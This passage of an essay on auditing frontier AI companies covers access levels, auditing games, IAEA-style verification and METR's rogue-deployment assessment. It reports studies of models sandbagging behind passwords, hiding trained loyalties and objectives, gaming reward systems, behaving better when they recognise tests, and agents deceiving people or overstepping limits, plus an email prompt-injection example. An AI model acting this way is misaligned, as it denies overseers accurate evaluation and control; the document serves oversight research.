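*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a milder position later that year, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. A third claimed advantage, that they show how the system would behave in practice, now looks doubtful because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

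### What a clean result is worth

The case for deeper access has three premises:

1. A clean result supports a conclusion of safety only so far as the test would have found a problem if there were one.
2. Some problems show only in a model's internals, in the records of its training, or in versions without safeguards.
3. An auditor who cannot examine those things is unlikely to find such problems.

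If all three are true, a clean result from an auditor with deeper access can support a stronger conclusion.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts numbers on the first premise. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem and 900 do not. A test that catches the problem 30% of the time will pass 70 of the bad models along with all 900 good ones, so 70 of the 970 models that pass, or about 7.2%, still have the problem. A test that catches it 90% of the time passes only 10 bad models, which leaves about 1.1%. In general, if the prior chance of a problem is π and the test would catch it with probability d, the chance that remains after a clean result is

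π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

Both auditors could truthfully report that they found nothing, but the weaker test reduced the auditor's worry by just over a quarter, while the stronger one reduced it by almost nine-tenths.

Repeating a weak test may add little assurance, because runs of the same test usually miss the same things. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves. If each run had an independent 30% chance of catching the misbehavior, seven clean runs would lower that probability to about 0.9%. But if the model misbehaves only when a certain subject comes up, even a thousand prompts about other subjects will miss it.

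Although the premises imply that shallow access will miss some problems, it doesn't follow that deep access will find them. Auditors also need methods for using deep access in ways that make them more likely to detect problems, and they may not have any.

Nobody can measure that chance directly on a real frontier model, because nobody has a full list of its problems. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team trains a problem into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

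### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can run standard sets of questions, write attacks by hand, or use software to search for prompts that make the model fail. The auditor can also estimate how often the model behaves a certain way on inputs like those tested. One successful attack establishes a failure, but Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can rule out failures without further assumptions about the model.

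For some questions, an auditor needs only a model's outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. In one experiment, which used 1,650 simple classifiers built for the purpose, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Letting a reasonably large auditor network see more of a classifier's outputs cut the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while letting it see the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the difference in treatment is the difference between two averages of the outputs.

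In a second experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Its score improved only when it could see the numbers behind the answers. These were toy classifiers with five inputs each, but the result clearly illustrates the second premise, since more testing did not make up for the missing access.

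Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, to favour a particular politician in harmful ways under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried to detect this loyalty with five black-box techniques, including asking direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. None of the techniques exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew which conditions triggered it. Once the auditors knew whom the model favoured, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

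Lamerton and Roger made only 30 attempts for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, so the true rates may be a little above zero. But in the Bayes example, a test with no chance of success leaves the risk at 10%. An auditor who spent months on such tests would learn nothing about hidden loyalties, though they might learn a lot about other things.

### Gray-box access

Gray-box access can include the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The line between gray-box and black-box access is not fixed. Brundage and colleagues count word probabilities as black-box access, along with the chain of thought, which is the model's written reasoning. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw, not just label the access "gray-box".

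Probabilities let an auditor search for attacks more efficiently, because the auditor can tell when a prompt has made a forbidden answer more likely. A readable chain of thought can help show whether a false answer was deliberate. Activations let the auditor train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise an internal pattern, such as one that tends to accompany lying.

Goyal and colleagues tested how well probes detected lies by four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a false answer to a question it otherwise got right. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer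 added 0.01 or less. With 100 example conversations and that layer, probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. With 3,000 examples and the layer, they reached 0.98.

A limited view of the internals gave nearly all of the benefit, which is good news for companies that worry about trade secrets. But the probes learned to detect a particular type of lie. With full access and all the data, they scored an average of 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on new types, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user says they want to cause harm. On one new type, the probes failed completely for two of the models. More training examples often made the probes slightly worse on new types, probably because they fitted the old type too closely.

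A clean result from such a probe therefore supports a conclusion like "we found no sign of the kinds of lying that our detector recognises", but readers might easily take the result to mean that the model was honest.

### White-box access

With white-box access, an auditor can design attacks using gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or weight would change the output. Casper and colleagues noted that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. The auditor can also disturb the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence of robustness than behaving well on a list of prompts.

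In principle, white-box work can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, and no classifier can tell which from the model's internal state, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests could only produce examples in which the model did not seem to be doing so. Casper and colleagues conceded that doing this sort of white-box analysis thoroughly on large models was an unsolved problem.

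In an early auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of investigators discovered the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team restricted to an API failed. This supports the case for access, but the game compared only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data. The result therefore cannot show which of the two mattered, or whether the API team was just unlucky.

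In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation, or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

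| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus making the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus making the model write the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus starting the model's answers for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
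| Conversation, plus adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools needed only black-box access. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The tool that adjusted activations towards honesty hurt performance the most, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

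Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can turn up relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. In one case a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. In two-thirds of the runs where agents were offered the raw-text technique, they never used it. A person with more time, or a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, might have done better with the same evidence.

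This is the most serious difficulty for the argument from access, and other experiments support it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that tools which describe activations in words give auditing agents no clear gains. *Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains its own behaviour faithfully, black-box prompting does at least as well as every white-box method. It also warns that a white-box tool can appear to help only because using it leads the auditor to ask better questions. To rule that out, researchers have to compare an auditor using the tool with a black-box auditor who has the same budget.

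White-box methods have helped in some tests. *Pando* found that a method based on gradients helped when models gave no explanation or a misleading one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about patients. All three of its white-box methods helped an agent find racial bias, but adjusting the activations lowered the agent's recovery score for age bias by 0.21. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic reported better results with a newer tool that translates activations into readable text. It tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation made the model put chocolate into every recipe and ask for tips. Agents with the tool outperformed agents without it and could succeed without seeing the training data.

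*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out a weakness that all of these games share. Researchers plant the behaviours with narrow training, the results depend heavily on how they do that training, and nobody knows whether the results carry over to problems that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave obvious traces that make the games too easy, and it may favour certain tools for reasons unrelated to real audits.

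The evidence so far suggests that white-box access helps auditors find some problems and that they cannot yet predict which ones. Having the weights does not by itself raise the chance of detection, so an auditor who reports "full white-box access" should also state which methods they used and how often those methods have caught planted problems.

### Fine-tuning and sandbagging

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, is probably the most useful thing white-box access allows. It matters most when a model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in tests. If a sandbagging model can help design a weapon, the company may release it with too few safeguards.

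*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. It had the weights from the start, but during the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, it could only read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes.

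The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, including a small Llama model padded out to look bigger. It also wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger, a large model that the red team had trained to imitate a small one.

The probes had given high deception scores for Cedar on many tasks. The blue team had some reason for not trusting them, since the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, one of the habits the red team had added to cause confusion. Auditors who have a signal still need some way to know that it is the right one.

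In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden performance, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Overall, the team still got only two of five right. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis showed that training Oak on one example would have raised its score on that task by about 35 percentage points.

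The method also produced false alarms, since one example also raised a harmless model's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points. The earlier Bayes example left out false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90% of bad models but also flags 20% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them bad, it flags 90 bad models and 180 good ones, so two-thirds of the accusations are wrong. A clean result is still nearly as informative as before, because about 1.4% of the models that pass are bad. False alarms mainly make accusations less reliable, and an auditor who raises too many false alarms will soon have trouble getting anyone to act on a correct accusation.

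Taylor and colleagues therefore separate removing sandbagging from detecting it. In the short term, they recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task before measuring their abilities. The auditor can then report what the model can do without deciding whether it was holding back. This training works for tasks where someone can write a correct answer, and it worked on both sandbaggers in the game. But passwords are an artificial way to make a model underperform, and training might be less effective on a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals. The study had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it cannot provide reliable detection rates.

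### Versions without safeguards

When a public model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but learns little about whether the model could have helped. A version without safeguards lets the auditor test this. The company can switch off the filters around the model, or provide a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse.

An auditor with access to a version of the model without safeguards can measure dangerous abilities directly and estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. The risk is realistic because, as Casper and colleagues note, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. They add that black-box auditors often cannot study filters separately from the model. If the unguarded version answered 80 of 100 dangerous questions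 and the public version answered two, the auditor could conclude that the safeguards worked well on those questions and that safety there depended almost entirely on them. With the public version alone, the auditor could not tell whether the safeguards had blocked the other answers or the model knew very little.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that helpful-only versions can also reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power that safety training has suppressed without removing. That may be right, but such a tendency is harder to interpret than a dangerous ability, because a helpful-only version is a different model from the one the public uses. If it schemes and the public version does not, safety training may have removed the tendency or only hidden it, and comparing the two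 versions' behaviour will not show which. The auditor would need to look at the internals or at how training changed the model.

### Earlier training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Testing several of them lets an auditor see when a behaviour appeared and whether it later went away.

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for examining earlier versions of a model, using the example of scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A finished model could escape detection if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure to interpret. An earlier version might have been clumsier or written its reasoning more plainly. If the outputs of half-trained versions mentioned gaming their training and those of the final version did not, the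 clean result on the final version would deserve much less trust. Finding no such signs at any checkpoint would be mildly reassuring.

The developer could run an outside evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and return the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can then follow up on anything strange. Testing can happen while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

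Apollo offers arguments for this but no experimental evidence. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies accepting the idea. The main difficulty, which Apollo acknowledges, is that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in real training, so it is unclear how to test for one correctly "even with perfect access". For now, checkpoints are probably more useful for tracking visible tendencies, such as how often a model reasons about what its grader wants, than for ruling out scheming.

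### Training data

Auditors with access to training data can find the cause of a problem before anyone finds the prompt that triggers it. They can search the data for illegal or abusive material, private information, examples that teach the model unwanted behaviour, and signs that an outsider has tampered with it. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found overlooked images of child abuse in widely used training sets, a finding that prompting a model could not realistically have established.

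Lamerton and Roger tried searching the data for the secret loyalties that their black-box tests had missed. They mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mix, and asked an AI model to rate how worrying each one was. The table shows what they found among the conversations with the highest rating.

| Share of harmful examples in the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, actually harmful |
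|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These samples are tiny, and the search missed many harmful examples. The first sample should have contained about 12, and only five of them got the highest rating. But an auditor doesn't need to find them all, because a single one might be enough to start an investigation. Searching tens of thousands of conversations at anything like these rates would turn up many. The auditor might also learn from one of them whom the model favoured, and knowing that was what made black-box tests begin to work.

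A more careful attacker could better avoid detection. Lamerton and Roger warn that other researchers have passed traits to models through innocent-looking data, which a search like this might miss entirely. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore conclude only that the data they received contain no obvious examples of the problem.

Apollo adds that tests on checkpoints can show that a model games its training in an artificial scenario, but only the real training records can show whether the developer repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. The records may also show whether the cause was one faulty data set, which is fairly easy to fix, or a pressure present across hundreds of training tasks. Apollo suggests starting small, for example by sharing only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. A developer could also run the auditor's search on its own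 computers and return only the scores, though the auditor would have trouble improving the search without seeing some of the raw data.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave well only when it is being tested. This possibility weakens what an auditor can conclude from every kind of access discussed so far that involves running the model, because even a closer view of a test shows only how the model behaves when tested.

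The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

To make the simulation realistic, they copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared the results with records of their own staff using it. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the tasks involved chances for sabotage, the models could usually tell. The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject, which are hard to remove from a test of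 sabotage.

Some of the models also mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 in 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its chain of thought, so this is very weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. The models often mentioned a test and then treated the task as real, so a mention does not show that a model acted on the suspicion. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

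Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. Apollo Research describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. At least part of o3's good behaviour therefore depended on its thinking that it was being tested. An auditor with only black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

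An auditor who reads only the chain of thought can also miss test awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. In other testing, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text found signs of awareness in 16% of cases, but in less than 1% of conversations with real users who had agreed to share them. The difference suggests the tool was detecting something real, though it may well have missed some cases.

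Auditors can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic dampened the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants companies that do this in their own tests to give outside evaluators the same ability. It also asks for access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards.

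If there is an even chance that the model recognises the whole exercise and behaves perfectly throughout, the test that would otherwise catch a hidden problem 90% of the time catches it only 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then leaves a 5.8% risk of a problem, rather than 1.1%. If suppressing recognition cut the chance of recognition to 10%, the remaining risk would be about 2.1%. But auditors have to estimate that chance from the signs of recognition their tools can detect, and a model that recognised the test without producing those signs would look the same as one that hadn't recognised it.

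## From one tested model to a whole company

An auditor who had unlimited access to one model and proved it was safe would still know fairly little about the company that made it. If the company runs twelve AI systems, and each independently has a 5% chance of a serious problem, the chance that at least one has a problem is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Proving that one system is safe only lowers that to 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

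Real systems are rarely independent. If all twelve used the same underlying model and the same safeguards, a good result for one would be evidence that the others were also sound, and the auditor could conclude much more from the audit. But the auditor would have to know that the systems shared these things, and testing only one of them cannot establish that.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole company. They think auditors of AI companies are especially prone to these errors, partly because the easiest parts to examine are not always the riskiest.

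Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and taking it as typical. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while its engineers use a stronger, unreleased model that can edit its successor's training code. The company may also have preview versions for business partners, versions with different guardrails for government agencies, and copies of model weights in a customer's own data centre.

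Configuration drift is a change in the system around a model that makes an earlier finding out of date, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's filter blocks 98 of 100 requests for malware. In April, after complaints from security researchers, the company relaxes the filter, which then blocks only 60. A finding can also be misleading from the start if the auditor tested a trial copy whose settings differed from the public system's, or if the company sends some users' questions to a different model at busy times.

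A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, an email assistant might combine a model that refuses to help steal data, a search tool that finds only the user's own files, and a mail tool that sends messages only from the user's own account. Each part passes its test. But if an attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to forward the latest tax return, the assistant could mistake it for a request from the user and comply. Conversely, a model that readily deceives people in tests may pose little risk inside a system that tightly limits what it can do.

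Boundary mismatch concerns security. A company might protect its public API with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, yet let dozens of researchers copy the model weights from an internal server without anyone else's approval. An auditor who examined only the API would greatly underestimate the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

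An AAL-1 audit can rule out only a few of these errors, such as mistaking a model for the whole system built around it. An AAL-2 audit also checks that the company deploys the tested model, which rules out some configuration drift.

### What records and staff add

To avoid abstraction errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Records of computing use are a good place to start because they show where the company's activity is. If an internal coding agent uses more computing power than the public chatbot, auditors who examine only the chatbot miss the larger system. Gaps in the records are worrying because they may mean that someone is hiding something or that the company has lost track of its own hardware.

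Incident files record past failures, including ones that no outside tester would have thought to look for. A file might show that a filter was off for nine days before anyone noticed, which is evidence about both the filter and the company's monitoring. An empty file is harder to interpret, because it could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them. The auditor should therefore compare it with users' complaints and with messages in which staff raised concerns.

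Governance records, such as decision logs, approval emails and board minutes, let an auditor check whether a company follows its own rules. For example, a policy might require the head of safety to approve every release. The emails could show that the head of safety approved eleven of twelve releases, and that the company released the other model without approval, promising to finish the tests later. An auditor who had only read the policy or only tested the model would have missed this exception.

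Staff can explain how a process works in practice, which documents often leave out. Brundage and colleagues' list of kinds of access includes formal interviews, casual conversations, sitting in on meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. It also includes inquiries to people outside the company. For example, a cloud provider could confirm how many chips the company rents, which is better evidence than the company's own figure.

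If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. They also want someone to arbitrate disputes. This seems wise, because a company may have a good reason to withhold a document but be unable to explain that reason fully without revealing the document's contents.

### Who wrote the document

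An auditor with thousands of internal documents still has to decide which to believe. Brundage and colleagues argue that this requires knowing who is responsible for what, how staff produce documents, and what incentives the writers had.

The same memo, word for word, can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who wrote it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model passed all its checks before release, and then reads a memo stating that it did. A tester with nothing to gain might write such a memo 95% of the time if the model had passed and 10% of the time if it had not. By Bayes' rule, a memo from that tester would raise the probability to about 97%. A product manager whose bonus depended on the launch date might write it 95% of the time if the model had passed and 60% of the time if it had not, so the manager's memo would raise the probability only to about 86%.

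If the same manager wrote to a colleague that two checks had failed, the auditor should take it very seriously, because the manager had every reason not to write it. An email from the week of the launch is also usually better evidence than an account that staff wrote after learning that auditors were coming. Safety teams have incentives too, and one that wants a bigger budget may overstate a danger.

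An auditor may have to revise earlier judgements late in an audit. For example, if the auditor learns in a fifth-week interview that managers routinely soften test summaries, the auditor has to give less weight to every summary from the first four weeks.

### Correctness and completeness

A company's declaration to its auditor is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. If a company has ten models but lists only nine, and describes those nine accurately, its declaration is correct but incomplete. An auditor can check correctness by examining the entries, but as with the undisclosed training run, this will not reveal a missing entry. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and consider it the main challenge of verification at high levels of assurance.

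Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem much earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declare all their nuclear material, which inspectors then check site by site. They measure stocks and flows, review surveillance records, and close the accounts once a year. In an article for the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, who had managed a major reform of the system, wrote that these methods worked well for declared material but had "limited capability" to deal with the completeness of a state's declarations. Inspectors had tacitly assumed that each state's first report was complete.

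The discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s made that assumption untenable. The agency lacked access, though in principle it already had the authority it needed. According to the IAEA (2013), comprehensive agreements give it "both the right and the obligation" to verify that declarations are correct and complete.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can choose to accept. A state that accepts it gives the IAEA information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and about its nuclear research and its exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at two or 24 hours' notice and can collect environmental samples elsewhere.

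With this wider access, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA's definition requires that inspectors have found no indication of the state diverting declared material, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Even then, the agency does not claim absolute assurance.

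In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and the wording of its conclusions varied with what it could examine:

| Basis for inspection | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
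| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering specified items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement covering selected facilities (the five nuclear powers in the treaty) | 5 | Material in those facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed |
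| Outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | None |

An auditor who has tested one public model is in roughly the same position as the inspectors in India, Israel and Pakistan, who can draw conclusions only about specified items. Wide access is not enough by itself. In the table, 61 states had a protocol in force, but the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

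The evaluation takes time because no single piece of evidence can show that nothing is missing. Hooper's article for the IAEA describes a long series of comparisons. Inspectors check whether the state's equipment imports fit its declared programme, whether its research fits its stated plans, and whether environmental samples fit the activities declared at each site. They try to identify every plausible way the state could acquire material for a weapon. They also compare its declarations with satellite images, trade journals and information from third parties, and follow up each inconsistency. An AI auditor could similarly compare a company's list of models with its chip purchases, electricity bills, job advertisements and published research.

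Inspectors depend heavily on a state's cooperation, because they may need to see people and places that the state has no legal duty to make available. South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult check of its first report, and the check eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated well at first but much less once problems appeared, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether North Korea's report was complete. If an AI company helps its auditors readily until they ask about an odd entry in its computing records, the auditors have a reason to investigate further.

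States also benefit from openness. After drawing the broader conclusion, the agency can check some declared material less often, because spent fuel is of little immediate use for a bomb if the state has no secret plant to process it. Hooper reports that the target time for detecting a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel rose from three months to a year. Good evidence that an AI company had no undisclosed systems might similarly justify lighter checks on its declared systems, which would give companies a reason to allow the wider access.

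### Where the comparison with software fails

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. That distinction works just as well for AI, though many of the IAEA inspectors' methods do not.

Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, AI chips give off no such signal, and anyone who gets hold of model weights can copy them without physical limits. A company could truthfully declare that its weights were on one server, but the declaration could be incomplete ten minutes later if someone copied them. Inspectors can also measure uranium enrichment to tell power station fuel from weapons material. In an AI data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find "no physical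 traces" separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. Electricity use might show that the chips were busy, but not what they were computing.

The IAEA also plans inspections around agreed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, above which it considers that someone could possibly make a nuclear explosive. The nearest equivalent in AI is a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, but this is not a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

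*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that verifying what an AI can do requires an inspector as capable as the AI, whereas an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them. This seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The worry is more reasonable for a model that might be hiding what it can do.

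Some of these objections have a good reply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a finished model may be intangible but points out that developing one at the frontier takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes a similar argument by Baker, who thinks verification might be manageable if it focuses on things like chips.

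The reply works best for large training runs. It helps much less with a copied or lightly modified model, which needs far less hardware to run. Auditors may therefore be able to show that a company has declared all its large training runs well before they can show the same for all its models.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was one of the first outside assessments to cover more than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

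METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

To assess the agents' means, METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling an adversary.

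The evidence on motive included cheating in METR's own tests and incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality and could fail. METR also drew on its stress test at Anthropic.

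METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Tests of public models could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends on which models the companies ran internally and how closely those models were monitored. Some of the evidence was still representation, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of them had, monitoring that reasoning would be less reliable than METR believed. The conclusion also depends on whether the companies shared their most capable models, which is a question of completeness.

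METR acknowledges that any company could leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The report covers four companies, but readers cannot know whether another started and dropped out. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it had a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its reliance on good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. However, no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor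 edits in response to their comments.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wrote a private report for each, but its published conclusion is about all four together, so an insurer deciding which to cover would learn little about how they differ. The assessment covers several models and the safeguards around them, but only a narrow set of risks. It does not cover, for example, how likely users are to become dependent on a company's chatbot.

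METR's own documents show why it helps to know who a document is for. The *Progress Report*, which METR addressed to its supporters, describes the same project as the most rigorous of its kind and says its conclusion did not need the caveats of earlier work, but leaves out the silent exits and the redactions. An auditor who found two documents that differed in this way in a company's files would be right to rely more on the one that listed the problems.

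### Why conclusions expire

METR limited its conclusion to February and March 2026. It expected that within months agents would be able to start much more robust rogue deployments, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. It considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments tied to a model's public release. That makes sense, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all.

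How long an audit's conclusion stays current depends on how often the things it relies on change. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a month, the chance that none has happened after t months is e^(−λt). Suppose a company changes its chatbot's settings twice a month on average and reorganises its safety team once every two years. After one month, there is about a 14% chance that the settings are the same and about a 96% chance that the safety team is. A conclusion that depends on both will go out of date about as fast as one that depends only on the settings.

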